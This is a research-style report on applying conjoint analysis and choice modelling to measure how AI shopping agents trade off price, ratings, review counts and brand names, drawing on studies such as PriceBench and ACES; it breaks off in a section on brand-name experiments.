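# Conjoint designs for estimating how AI shopping agents weigh price, ratings, reviews and brand

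## What conjoint analysis measures and why it suits AI agents that buy

Conjoint analysis is a marketing research method for estimating how much each feature of a product affects whether people choose it. The researcher makes up products that differ in several features at once, collects many choices among them, and estimates the weight of each feature from those choices. For about fifty years the choosers were people. Since 2025 several research groups have given the same kind of task to AI agents, which here means large language models (programs trained on text to produce text) that pick one option from a set for a user.

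In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 such models 3,600 hotel bookings to make. In task 113, the first option is the voco Times Square South, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen with a guest score of 8.0 out of 10 from 1,406 reviews, at $148 a night. The second is the Kimpton Theta New York, a four-star hotel with a Times Square address and a score of 8.2 from 697 reviews, at $281. Both offer a standard king room with free cancellation and no breakfast. The prompt specifies a one-night stay in New York and instructs the model to choose, but includes no budget or description of the traveller. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma3 27B and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini) chose the cheaper room. Phi-4 Mini, Gemma3 4B and DeepSeek-R1 7B chose the more expensive one.

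Neither choice is a mistake, since many travellers would accept either room, but the bill differs by $133 depending on which model made the booking. Kireyev points out that several hotels usually still qualify after a user sets a budget cap, a minimum star rating and a preferred neighborhood. Users can't be expected to spell out the rest. As Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, anyone who had to specify which signals to prioritise might as well do the shopping alone. The agent's own weighting of price against quality therefore determines what the user gets. Differences between models also affect market shares. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models the same eight fitness watches in shuffled positions. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini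 2.5 Flash bought it only about 25% of the time.

### Products as bundles of attributes

Task 113 doesn't show why the models chose different hotels. The Kimpton has an extra star, a slightly better score, a different address, a wine hour and another brand name, and any of these might have decided the choice. If a model weighed all of them, its choice shows only whether together they outweighed the extra $133. To estimate how much each feature matters, the researcher needs many choices in which the features don't always occur together.

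In conjoint analysis, an attribute is a product feature that the researcher varies, and its levels are the values it can take. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes hotel rooms by seven attributes. The view is of the city or the harbour, the floor is the 10th, 18th or 26th, and the price is one of five amounts from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. Club access, the contents of the minibar, a guest smartphone and the cancellation terms each have two levels. The levels combine into 480 possible rooms. The researchers paired the rooms at random, using each once, to make 240 choice sets. A choice set is the group of options that the agent sees together and picks one from.

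Among the 480 made-up rooms, an expensive room is exactly as likely to face the harbour as a cheap one. Real hotels charge more for harbour views, so someone who studied only real bookings would struggle to tell guests who pay for the view from guests who take a high price as a sign of a good room. The made-up rooms let the researcher separate the effect of the view from the effect of the price. If harbour rooms are chosen more often than city rooms that are otherwise alike, the view carries positive weight, and the price gap at which that advantage disappears measures how much the view is worth.

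Conjoint analysis usually gives each attribute level a number, called its part-worth. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) summarises the theory, a product is a bundle of attributes, and the consumer chooses the bundle whose part-worths have the highest total. In an invented example, a harbour view adds 0.6, free cancellation adds 0.3, and every extra HK$400 subtracts 0.4. A non-refundable harbour-view room then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and narrowly loses to a refundable city room that is HK$400 cheaper and scores 0.3. Adding part-worths in this way assumes that the view is worth the same on the 10th floor as on the 26th, and there is no guarantee that an agent chooses like this.

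The same numbers yield a willingness to pay, the price increase that exactly offsets an improvement in another attribute. Here the view is worth 0.6 ÷ 0.4 × HK$400 = HK$600. Because this is a rate of exchange between two attributes, it would stay at HK$600 if all the part-worths doubled. That is a large part of its appeal, because utility coefficients have no natural units, as Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) note in *Agentic-Priors*. A weight of 0.6 for a harbour view is meaningless on its own, but anyone can judge whether HK$600 is a reasonable amount to pay for one.

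Asking respondents directly how important price is leaves open which range of prices is at stake, and lets them call everything important. People are also poor at putting a dollar value on a single feature. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025), in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, thought that a language model might do better. They asked OpenAI's GPT how much more it would pay for toothpaste with fluoride than without, and put a similar question about deodorant without aluminum. The median answer was $1.00 in both cases. They judged direct questioning inferior to conjoint-style choices and dropped it. The medians may match partly because of the wording of the prompts. The paper also reports that GPT gave only whole-dollar amounts when asked for "an amount in dollars", and included cents once the prompt mentioned them.

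A more basic objection applies to an agent that buys. Its statement about the importance of price and its booking are separate outputs that may not agree, and only the booking spends the user's money.

### From ranked bundles to random utility

The idea came from mathematical psychology. Debreu in 1960 and Luce and Tukey in 1964 introduced what *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* calls additive conjoint measurement. It starts from purely qualitative comparisons, in which a person says only which of two alternatives with several attributes ranks higher. If the rankings meet certain consistency conditions, each attribute level can be given a number so that adding up the numbers for each alternative reproduces the whole ordering.

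According to Quirk's *A short history of conjoint analysis*, Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, saw that this might explain how buyers make complicated purchases. Green and Vithala Rao published the first marketing treatment in 1971. In early studies, people sorted or rated cards that each described a complete product. In 1986, Green wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that conjoint analysis was generally recognised as the most widely applied way to measure buyers' trade-offs.

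Shoppers usually pick one item, though, and rarely rank the options. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972; published in 1974) supplied a statistical model for this kind of data. McFadden was an economist working on urban travel, and he later told the story in Access Magazine. Because people's tastes differ, a change in cost or travel time leads some travellers to switch and others to stay with their current choice. A forecaster can predict what share will switch without being able to predict what any one traveller will do.

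Economists call this random utility, and Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, give it in one line:

$$U = V + \varepsilon$$

U is the total attraction of an option. V is the systematic part, in practice a weighted sum of the attributes, and each coefficient is a utility weight. The error term ε covers everything else that affected the choice. The buyer takes the option with the highest U, but the researcher can work out only V and so predicts the probability that the buyer will choose each option. The conditional logit model computes this probability from the V of every option in the choice set.

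With people, ε can reflect varying tastes and moods. Its meaning is less obvious for a single language model. Reusens and colleagues treat it as sampling noise around one fixed set of weights, so they fit one simple model per agent rather than a more complex one that allows for a population with differing tastes. But both they and Kireyev ran their agents at temperature 0, where a language model returns its most likely answer almost every time. That leaves little sampling noise, so most of ε must reflect what the researcher's formula leaves out, for instance an attribute that matters only in combination with another.

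McFadden's own test of the method shows how a choice model can predict accurately and still mislead. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers and predicted 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden conceded that the team had been right partly for the wrong reasons: it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus, and these errors cancelled out. A model of an AI agent can likewise predict total sales well while getting individual weights wrong, so a good overall fit doesn't show that it has correctly estimated the price of one rating point.

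### The model as respondent and the model as buyer

Two similar-looking lines of research apply conjoint analysis to language models. In one, the model stands in for human survey respondents. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) tell GPT that it is a customer, selected at random while shopping for laptops, and then offer it a MacBook Air and a Microsoft Surface with varying prices and specifications. They hope that a model trained on what consumers write will answer roughly as consumers would, at a fraction of the cost of a survey. In their October 2025 text, they described the estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In the abstract as revised in April 2026, however, they report that the estimates are sometimes comparable, often inaccurate and in some cases have the wrong sign, and they conclude that the models should supplement human studies, not replace them.

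Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) reached a similar view in *Large Language Models for Market Research* after pooling 50 real answers about COVID-19 vaccines with increasing numbers of model-written answers. The resulting estimates were far from the human benchmark, and for most models they moved further from it as more synthetic data was added. To correct this, they use a small sample with both human and model answers to learn how the two differ, then adjust the remaining model answers. This saved between 24.9% and 79.8% of the data or cost. Arcanjo and colleagues use a model to estimate what a new user would pay for each attribute, then revise the estimate based on the user's real choices.

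All of this work treats people as the standard and any gap between model and human as an error to fix. When the model is the buyer, the gap is part of the finding. If an agent would pay five times as much as most travellers for an extra point of review score, it is a poor simulated respondent, but a user who books through it would still have their money spent at that rate. Kireyev and Reusens et al. both explicitly set simulation aside to study the model's own choices, and this report focuses on the buying agent from here on.

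Allouah and colleagues tell their agent that the user has stated no requirements and that it should judge what would suit "a typical person". The weights they recover may therefore reflect the model's picture of typical human taste, along with whatever else influences its choices. This mixture is not a problem for describing what the agent buys, but it means that rewording what the agent is told about the user could change the weights.

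Conjoint analysis arguably suits AI agents better than people. An agent can answer enough questions for researchers to estimate its individual weights. Kireyev collected up to 7,200 answers from each model, whereas the 30 participants in Cherep and colleagues' human comparison made 50 decisions each. Fifty decisions are few for estimating one person's weights, so human results are usually averages across many people. People may also choose differently in a survey than when they are spending money. This is less of a problem for an agent because the test and the job take nearly the same form, in which the model reads product data and returns a choice. However, Kireyev notes that agents that use tools and work over many turns are still untested on these tasks.

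### What an implicit weight claims

Researchers call the weights implicit because nobody set them. GPT-4o's code, for example, does not specify a price for a harbour view. The weights mean only that, across the choice sets in the experiment, the agent chose much as a buyer with those weights would have. Reusens and colleagues therefore ask whether the choices "can be rationalized by a standard discrete choice model", and found that those of several smaller language models could not.

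Conjoint analysis doesn't require the model to want anything, just as choice models of people never required conscious calculation. McFadden argued that forecasts based on self-interest are often approximately right because people learn rules that keep them from acting plainly against it, and doubted that people could do the full calculation if they tried. With language models, we also have to leave open whether a choice reflects a preference at all. Kireyev found that many models favour chain hotels over independents of the same price and measured quality, but could not say whether this is a preference or an association learned from the training text. The independent hotel loses the booking in either case, and choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

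A weight is also specific to the conditions that produced it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) take two matched products, add a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of them, and raise its price until the agent picks it only half the time. They define the premium at that point as a threshold for a given model, prompt, set of products and balance of display orders, rather than as a willingness to pay for the sentence. They warn that the threshold need not mark a point of indifference. One reason is that an agent that always takes the first option will pick each product exactly half the time once the researcher balances the display order, even though it may never have compared the products.

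That caution applies to every figure from the four studies that supply most of the evidence on agents as buyers. Allouah and colleagues estimated weights for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash using ACES, a mock web store they built that shows eight products in a grid and randomises their positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. Cherep and colleagues built ABxLab, which alters the pages of a web shop before the agent reads them. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials, mostly on pairs of catalogue products with differing prices, ratings and persuasive messages. Reusens and colleagues estimated what Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Pro would pay for features of a Hong Kong hotel room, using an earlier study of human guests as a reference point. Kireyev's PriceBench covers the most models, 28 from eight providers, and draws its tasks from 179 real New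 York hotels. The models in all four studies now have successors, so a number from any of these studies means little without the name of the model that produced it.

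## Building the products and the choice sets

In a shop's real catalogue, price, rating and review count tend to rise together. An agent that keeps buying the expensive, highly rated, much-reviewed kettle might be responding to the rating, the reviews or both.

The table shows how two invented agents score four invented kettles, first as the catalogue lists them and then after a researcher has shuffled the ratings and review counts. The ratings agent adds 3 points for every extra 0.2 stars, subtracts 2 points for every extra $10 and ignores reviews. The reviews agent adds 2 points each time the review count doubles, subtracts 1 point for every extra $10 and ignores ratings. Each attribute contributes zero points at its lowest level.

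| Kettle | Catalogue listing | Ratings agent | Reviews agent | Shuffled listing | Ratings agent | Reviews agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20, 4.1 stars, 100 reviews | 0 | 0 | $20, 4.3 stars, 800 reviews | 3 | 6 |
| B | $30, 4.3 stars, 200 reviews | 1 | 1 | $30, 4.7 stars, 100 reviews | 7 | −1 |
| C | $40, 4.5 stars, 400 reviews | 2 | 2 | $40, 4.1 stars, 200 reviews | −4 | 0 |
| D | $50, 4.7 stars, 800 reviews | 3 | 3 | $50, 4.5 stars, 400 reviews | 0 | 1 |

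In the catalogue, the two agents give every kettle the same score, so they would make the same choices no matter how many times the researcher asked. Those choices show only that the gain from one step up in rating and reviews, minus the loss from one step up in price, is 1 point. After the shuffle, the ratings agent buys kettle B and the reviews agent buys kettle A. One shuffle isn't enough to estimate all three weights, but the researcher can estimate each one by reshuffling for every choice set, which makes the attributes uncorrelated on average.

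Real catalogues are less tidy than this one, and with enough data a statistician could usually extract some estimate from them. But expensive kettles also differ in ways the listing doesn't record, and the estimated price effect includes the effect of those differences. Collecting more catalogue data doesn't correct this.

### Three ways to make the products

Allouah and colleagues start from real Amazon listings, eight in each of eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines, and disturb them. For every choice set they draw a new price $p'$, rating $r'$ and review count $n'$ for each product from its original values:

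$$p' = p\,e^{0.3 z_1}, \qquad r' = r + \alpha\,(5 - r), \qquad n' = n\,e^{z_2}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard normal draws, so price and review count are each multiplied by a lognormal factor, and $\alpha$ is uniform between −0.8 and 0.8. About two times in three, a $100 product ends up between $74 and $135, and a product with 1,000 reviews ends up with roughly 370 to 2,700. A rating of 4.5 can land between 4.1 and 4.9. The randomly assigned badges are "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a low-stock warning. Each category has 500 such sets, for a total of 4,000.

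The agent therefore sees products that could exist, with their real titles and pictures. But the random changes leave much of the catalogue's correlation in place, because the most expensive washing machine usually stays near the top after a random 30% change. To deal with this, Allouah and colleagues give each product its own constant in the choice model, called a product fixed effect. The constant absorbs everything about the product that stays the same, so the price weight is estimated only from the random changes. It also absorbs the brand, so this design can't estimate a separate weight for brand.

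Reusens and colleagues do not use a catalogue. Their 480 rooms cover every combination of the attributes, so the choice model needs no product constants. The attributes and levels come from the earlier study of human guests, where they were chosen with the managers of a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. This allows a direct comparison with what those guests would pay. Covering every combination also produces some odd rooms. One has a harbour view, the 26th floor, club access, every extra and free cancellation for HK$1,600, while another has none of these and costs HK$3,200. An agent will rarely encounter such rooms on a booking site and might treat them as suspicious.

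PriceBench falls between these two approaches. Kireyev took 179 New York hotels from four travel sites and kept each one's star rating, neighbourhood, chain and amenities fixed. The other six attributes change every time a hotel appears. Kireyev draws the price at random from the hotel's own listed range, varies the review score by up to 0.2 points and the review count by up to 10%, and redraws the room type, breakfast and cancellation terms. Every card remains a plausible listing, and the pool covers prices from $45 to $1,650 a night.

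However, PriceBench randomizes some attributes only within a narrow range. A hotel with 1,406 reviews can be shown with between about 1,265 and 1,547, a difference that would hardly affect anyone's choice, so the estimated weight on review count comes almost entirely from differences between hotels. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the review score. Hotels that differ in their reviews also differ in location, reputation and the name shown on the card, and Kireyev's main model has no constant for each hotel to account for these differences. Some of the estimated effect of a review point may therefore come from other things that well-reviewed hotels share.

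Of the three designs, ACES gives the cleanest evidence of how much weight agents give to a rating or a review count. The made-up rooms are better for comparing agents with people, and PriceBench is closest to what an agent would encounter when booking. Cherep and colleagues take a fourth approach, using matched pairs of catalogue products.

### Choosing the levels

Allouah and colleagues wanted disturbances large enough to change the agent's choice but small enough to keep the market recognisable. Too narrow a range leaves nothing to measure, but too wide a range fills the experiment with products nobody would consider, and the agent's response to those may have little to do with how it chooses among reasonable ones.

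The price range also limits what the results can support. The widest price gap between two of the Hong Kong rooms is HK$1,600. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini-3.1-Pro that the user's employer was paying and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, the fitted weights implied that it would pay HK$92,562 for club access, 58 times that gap. The data can show that club access outweighs HK$1,600 in that condition, but the higher figure is a linear extrapolation far beyond the price differences tested. Even with no information about the user, Llama 3.3 70B's figure for club access was HK$1,874, which is also outside the range.

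Buecheler and colleagues handle this better. They test eight price premiums for a sales phrase, from 0 to 26%, spaced more closely near zero, where most agents switch. If an agent still picks the more expensive product more than half the time at 26%, they report 26% as a lower bound on the phrase's value and give no point estimate. Anyone who reports willingness to pay could do the same.

Price needs more than two levels. Kireyev found that price hardly affected the choices of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B up to about $200 a night, but both models were much less likely to choose anything more expensive. An experiment with one low and one high price would make that sudden drop look gradual. Reusens and colleagues used five prices, which is enough to reveal such a drop. Drawing prices from a continuous range, as ACES and PriceBench do, lets the researcher test several curves after collecting the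 data.

Review counts are best varied by multiplication, because 50 more reviews matter far more for a product with 20 than for one with 20,000, where they make almost no difference. The researcher can use levels that double, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400, or multiply the original count by a random factor, as in ACES. The choice model then uses the logarithm of the count, which assumes that each doubling has the same effect.

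The ACES formula moves each rating by a share of its distance from 5, which keeps every product at or below 5 stars but varies the ratings of good products much less than those of mediocre ones. A 4.8 can move by at most 0.16, and a 3.5 by as much as 1.2. The estimated rating weight therefore depends mostly on lower-rated products, though sellers of highly rated products may care most about the step from 4.7 to 4.8. If the products are invented, a researcher can simply draw all their ratings from the same short list instead.

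### Putting options side by side

The 480 rooms could form 114,960 different pairs, but human participants can answer only a handful of such questions. Most participants in the formative phase of *Assessing preferences for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) delivery services via online pharmacies*, a study in Kenya, thought they could manage between 7 and 10 before tiring. Researchers therefore select a fraction of the combinations. The tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, for example, cuts 432 possible alternatives to 96 and arranges them in 48 pairs.

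One way to choose the fraction is to use an efficient design, in which software searches for the choice sets that should give the smallest standard errors. The usual measure, D-efficiency, summarizes the expected uncertainty of all the weights in one number. *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices*, a survey of blood donors, lists four principles of efficient design. Each level should appear equally often (level balance), and attributes should vary independently (orthogonality). The options in a set should differ on as many attributes as possible (minimal overlap) and be about equally attractive (utility balance). Utility balance matters because when one option is clearly better, the choice is predictable and the researcher learns little from it. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of surveys on medical AI, found that efficient designs were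 the most common kind, used in 13 of the 25 experiments whose design method was reported.

Reusens and colleagues paired rooms at random, which is wasteful by these standards. View has two levels, so in about half of their 240 pairs both rooms have the same view and the choice gives no direct evidence about the weight on view. In roughly 19% of random pairs, or about 45 of the 240, one room is at least as good on every attribute and costs no more. Any buyer who likes amenities and prefers lower prices would choose that room, whatever the exact weights.

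Still, random designs are a reasonable starting point for agents. Finding options that are about equally attractive requires a guess at the weights, and Alamri, Georgiou and Stylianou (2023), in *Discrete choice experiments*, note that researchers keep using orthogonal designs when they have no such prior information. Guessing is especially difficult for agents because one set of tasks often has to serve many models, and a pair that is closely balanced for a price-sensitive model is an easy decision for one that pays ten times as much for quality. The main reason to keep a design small also no longer applies. *Preferences for Mobile App Features* warns that a larger design can lower the quality of people's answers, but an agent that sees each question in a fresh session has no earlier questions to tire it.

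Random pairs are less informative when the agent is very decisive. The fitted model accounts for nearly all of Gemini-3.1-Pro's choices among the Hong Kong rooms, so its choices in most random pairs were predictable. For such an agent, the researcher can estimate rough weights from a few hundred random pairs, then build a second batch from pairs that those weights score as close.

Dominated options, which are worse in every respect, can also show whether respondents pick the better option. *Medical Brain Drain*, a survey of Italian medical students about job offers, dropped five students who had picked a strictly worse job. Allouah and colleagues ran a similar test on AI agents by showing them eight identical products and making one slightly better. When one listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it 25.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 0.5% of the time. When one rating was 0.1 higher,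 GPT-4o failed to pick that product 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash never.

Tests in which the products differ in only one attribute are best kept separate from the choices used for estimation, because agents seem to behave differently in them. In the main ACES experiment, where everything varies at once, Claude Sonnet 4's rating weight is 4.913 per star. With that weight, the conditional logit predicts that a product with a 0.1-star advantage over seven otherwise identical rivals should win about 19% of the time. In the test, it won 71% of the time. A small difference evidently counts for much more when nothing else on the page differs, so a data set that mixed both kinds of page would produce a weight that fits neither.

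Some human studies rule out dominated options by construction. In *Estimating the willingness-to-pay to avoid the consequences of foodborne illnesses*, treatment A always costs more and works faster than treatment B. This layout would be a mistake with agents, because a model that tends to choose whatever is labelled A would appear willing to pay for speed.

Sets can also have more than two products. PriceBench uses three, and an ACES page shows eight. Each choice from eight gives more information than a choice from two, because it shows that one product beat seven others, and the page looks more like a shop. But the agent has far more to read, and the analysis has to account for eight positions, whereas a single number describes any position effect in a pair.

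The number of options seems to change the weights only moderately. Kireyev's ranking of models by price sensitivity was similar for pairs and triples, with a rank correlation of 0.88 or 0.90 depending on the price formula. The models that reacted most strongly to price in pairs reacted slightly less strongly in triples. For five models, Kireyev also used weights from pairs to predict choices among five hotels. The models chose the predicted favourite 42% to 52% of the time, against 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the weights carry over, although the predictions were still wrong about half the time. Pairs are adequate for comparing models, but a forecast of market shares on an eight-product page should use choices among eight products.

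### How many choices are enough

Survey researchers often start from a rule of thumb by Johnson and Orme, which *Optimizing the design of a contraceptive microarray patch* uses for a study of women in India and Nigeria:

$$N > \frac{500\,c}{t \times a}$$

N is the number of respondents, c is the largest number of levels of any attribute, t is the number of choice sets per respondent, and a is the number of options in each set. With three levels, ten sets and two options, the minimum is 75 women per group. Orme advised at least doubling that minimum.

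With a single agent, N is 1, so the rule calls for showing each level of the attribute with the most levels at least 500 times. In the Hong Kong experiment, each of the five prices appears only 96 times. The rule is crude and was made for people, but the results suggest that 240 pairs are too few for some models. When Reusens and colleagues reran the experiment with the same rooms paired differently, Gemini-3.1-Pro's valuations barely changed, except for the floor. One of GPT-4o's two new estimates for a higher floor was close to zero. Llama 3.3 70B's new values for view and floor fell outside the range that rewording the prompt had produced.

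Sample size is best measured by the number of distinct choice sets, because at temperature 0 a repeated question almost always gets the same answer. Reversing the order of the options reveals the position effect but adds little about price or ratings. Kireyev's 7,200 answers per model come from only 450 pairs of hotels and 300 triples, shown repeatedly with redrawn details. To avoid overstating the precision of the main results, Kireyev calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. At a rate of $250 a night, the estimated willingness to pay for one more review point is $107 for GPT-5.4 (95% interval $94 to $121) and $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini ($819 to $1,574). Phi-4 Mini's interval is so wide because the model hardly responds to price, and dividing by a small, uncertain price weight magnifies every error.

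The number of choice sets needed can't be calculated exactly in advance, because it depends on the weights the experiment is meant to measure. *Medical Brain Drain* makes this point about choice experiments in general, and adds that the number also depends on the design, the statistical model and the amount of noise. The Kenyan team instead calculated the expected standard errors for a range of sample sizes and stopped where a larger sample would add little precision. With an agent, it is simpler still to run a pilot. As a rough guide, ACES had just under 4,000 usable choice sets per model, and its standard errors for Claude Sonnet 4 on price, rating and reviews were each about 5% of the weight. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so 1,000 sets would give about 10%, which is enough to tell most models apart but too imprecise to detect a small change after an update.

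### When a price implies something else

Allouah and colleagues, Reusens and colleagues and Kireyev all require the agent to choose a product. Their weights can therefore predict which product it buys, but not whether it would buy at all. In a conditional logit, only differences within a set affect the predicted choices, so raising every price by the same amount (or by the same percentage, where the model uses the logarithm of price) leaves those choices unchanged. Adding a "buy nothing" option would make it possible to estimate when the agent declines to buy, and real agents presumably need that option.

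The "buy nothing" option has no description, so the agent has to imagine what the user would do instead, and the displayed price may influence what it imagines. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) base their objection to simulated experiments on a task of this kind. They took 40 grocery products from Walmart, priced each at 11 levels from zero to twice its usual price, and asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a customer, whether it would buy. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. As the price rose, people bought less, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia excluded the price of zero.

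To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in blanks about the situation. When they raised the current price, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand and a later expiry date. A model might similarly take a high price as a sign of better quality or peak season, though their main evidence concerns the first three inferences.

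They trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $8. Do you buy?" can mean "what happens if someone sets the price to $8?", written P(buy | do(price = 8)) in causal inference, or "what happens on the occasions when the price is $8?", written P(buy | price = 8). In ordinary life, a product priced at $8 comes with a particular kind of shop and similarly priced rivals, and most of a language model's training text describes ordinary life. Randomly assigning prices doesn't solve this. It ensures that a human participant's past is unrelated to the price they see, but a model generates its simulated customer's past after reading the price, so that past can depend on it. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) makes the same criticism in its subtitle, "Your LLM-Simulated Experiment is an Observational Study".

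Filling in missing details, such as the customer's age and income, brought the model's answers closer to the human ones but did not fully fix them. When the competitor's price was stated, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never otherwise, which is far more attentive than real shoppers are. More detail could also make the predictions worse. In a replication with another group of people, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates was 0.225 with 14 demographic facts. Adding a measure of how freely the person spends reduced the gap to 0.097, but adding further psychological scores raised it back to about 0.2.

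Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment, including that the price was drawn at random and from what range. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by 1% to over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Part of the gain may come from a change in role, because the uninformed model played a customer while the informed one played an expert who predicts customers' behavior.

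The core of this objection does not apply to an agent that does the buying, because nobody is using the agent to predict people, and what it infers from a price is part of how it buys. If it takes $281 as a sign of a better hotel during the experiment, it will do the same on a booking site and spend the user's money accordingly. Because the researcher randomized the displayed price, the change in bookings is the true effect of showing that price to that agent.

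Showing the options together also removes one source of assumptions, because the agent can see the competitor's price instead of guessing it. Buecheler and colleagues rely on this by fully describing both products on their cards and varying only the price gap between them. They accept that a model may still treat price itself as a sign of quality, and regard that as a question of how to interpret the result.

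Some evidence suggests that agents do this. For several of the models Kireyev tested, the cheapest rooms were less attractive than slightly more expensive ones with the same measured quality. This was clearest for GPT-5.4 Nano. In the ACES tests where one of eight identical products was discounted, some models noticed the discount but rejected the product, saying that the price might be a display error, a temporary offer or an outdated listing. These stated reasons may not be what drove the choice.

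The objection still limits what a price weight means, because the weight is the agent's dislike of paying minus any quality it infers from a higher price. In the invented hotel example from the previous section, a harbour view adds 0.6 and every extra HK$400 subtracts 0.4, so the view is worth HK$600. Suppose the 0.4 combines a dislike of 0.5 with an offset of 0.1 because expensive rooms seem better. Measured against the dislike alone, the view is worth only HK$480. A hotel that wants to know how much more it can charge this agent needs the HK$600 figure. A user who wants to know how the agent values their money would want the HK$480 figure, which can't be worked out from the choices alone.

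How much the agent infers from the price will also vary with how much the page leaves out. A card that lists room size, age and noise leaves the agent less to guess from the price than one that lists only stars and reviews, so the test card should contain what the real page contains. Telling a buying agent that the prices are random is a poor default, because no user would do so and the agent might shop differently as a result. A second run that includes this statement could still be useful. If the same agent sees the same choice sets with and without it, the difference between the two price weights gives a rough measure of how much the agent was inferring from the price.

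## Brand names as an attribute

Brand names are harder to vary than prices. A researcher can list a kettle at almost any price and the listing will still look real, but a familiar brand name comes with whatever the model learned during training about the company's products, endorsements and customers. In *Incumbent Advantage*, a set of experiments on product recommendations, Chu and Hou (2026) treat all of this as one composite factor, because changing the name changes all of it at once.

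Besides the brand name, a listing's model codes, trademarked technologies, web address and even typical phrasing can reveal who made the product. If the researcher changes only the brand name, these details contradict it, and the agent may penalize the product for the inconsistency. Brand also has no numeric scale, so each name needs its own weight, measured against a reference brand. That weight depends on whether the reference is a famous rival, an obscure one or an invented name.

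Early evidence on brands came from text completion tasks. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) found that several models linked global brands with positive attributes and local brands with negative ones. The tasks did not involve purchases, and a model with those associations might still buy the cheaper local product.

### Brand in the ACES and PriceBench data

ACES can't estimate how much weight agents give to brand, because each product's fixed effect absorbs the effect of its brand. Allouah and colleagues found that agents never bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers in one comparison of market shares, but those staplers differed from their rivals in more than brand name.

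PriceBench reports brand weights, but they are not experimental. Kireyev classifies each hotel as Hilton, Marriott, IHG, Hyatt, Wyndham or independent. The card shows the hotel's name, and a hotel keeps its chain in every task, so each chain's weight comes from comparing different hotels. The weight is the chain's remaining advantage over independents after the model controls for price, stars, room type, cancellation, breakfast, review score and review count.

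Of the 28 models, 23 gave usable answers, and 11 of those preferred all five chains to an independent hotel with the same measured attributes. The largest weight was GPT-5.4's 2.17 for Wyndham, which means it would choose a Wyndham hotel about 90% of the time over an independent that matched it on every control. Location accounted for a good part of this apparent brand premium. When Kireyev added controls for the neighbourhood, only 7 of the 23 models still preferred all five chains, and GPT-5.4's Wyndham weight fell to 1.23, a choice rate of about 77%.

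The remaining premium could still have other causes. Kireyev removed the five Wyndham hotels one at a time, and GPT-5.4's weight stayed between 2.07 and 2.38, so no single hotel produced the premium. Marking luxury hotels separately also made almost no difference, which matters because the Marriott group includes both the Ritz-Carlton and the Fairfield Inn. Neither check rules out an unrecorded feature that the Wyndham hotels share. The number of models that prefer all five chains is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every chain is compared with the same independents. If those independents have a drawback that the data don't record, all five weights rise together.

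Kireyev suggests adding a constant for each hotel as a next step, but that constant would also absorb the effect of the hotel's chain. Printing a chain's name on an independent hotel's card would test the name's effect more directly.

Kireyev also tested whether models from the same company favour the same chains. The average correlation between two models' chain weights was 0.079 within a provider and 0.090 across providers. Randomly reshuffling the provider labels gave results at least as favourable to a shared company preference about half the time (p = 0.48). With only five weights per model, the test could miss a modest similarity within providers, but it gives no support for predicting one model's brand preferences from another's. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's preferences were spread fairly evenly over the five chains, while GPT-5.4 strongly favoured Wyndham.

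### One page under several names

A researcher can isolate the effect of a brand name by keeping a product page fixed and changing the brand it appears to come from. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) did this for 24 Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel. For each question, they took five product pages from different brands' official sites and had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek V3.2 rank them without searching the web.

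They altered only one of the five pages, choosing the one that had ranked closest to third in a trial run so that it could move up or down. They replaced every brand name, product name, technology, code and web address on it with a placeholder, then filled the placeholders in five ways. Each page appeared equally often in each position. The experiment produced 38,400 rankings, including those for versions with reworded text.

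| Brand on the page | Product name | Places gained over the invented brand |
|---|---|---|
| True brand | Real | 0.44 |
| True brand | Invented | 0.30 |
| Better-known rival | Invented | 0.24 |
| Less-known rival | Invented | 0.19 |
| Invented brand | Invented | 0 |

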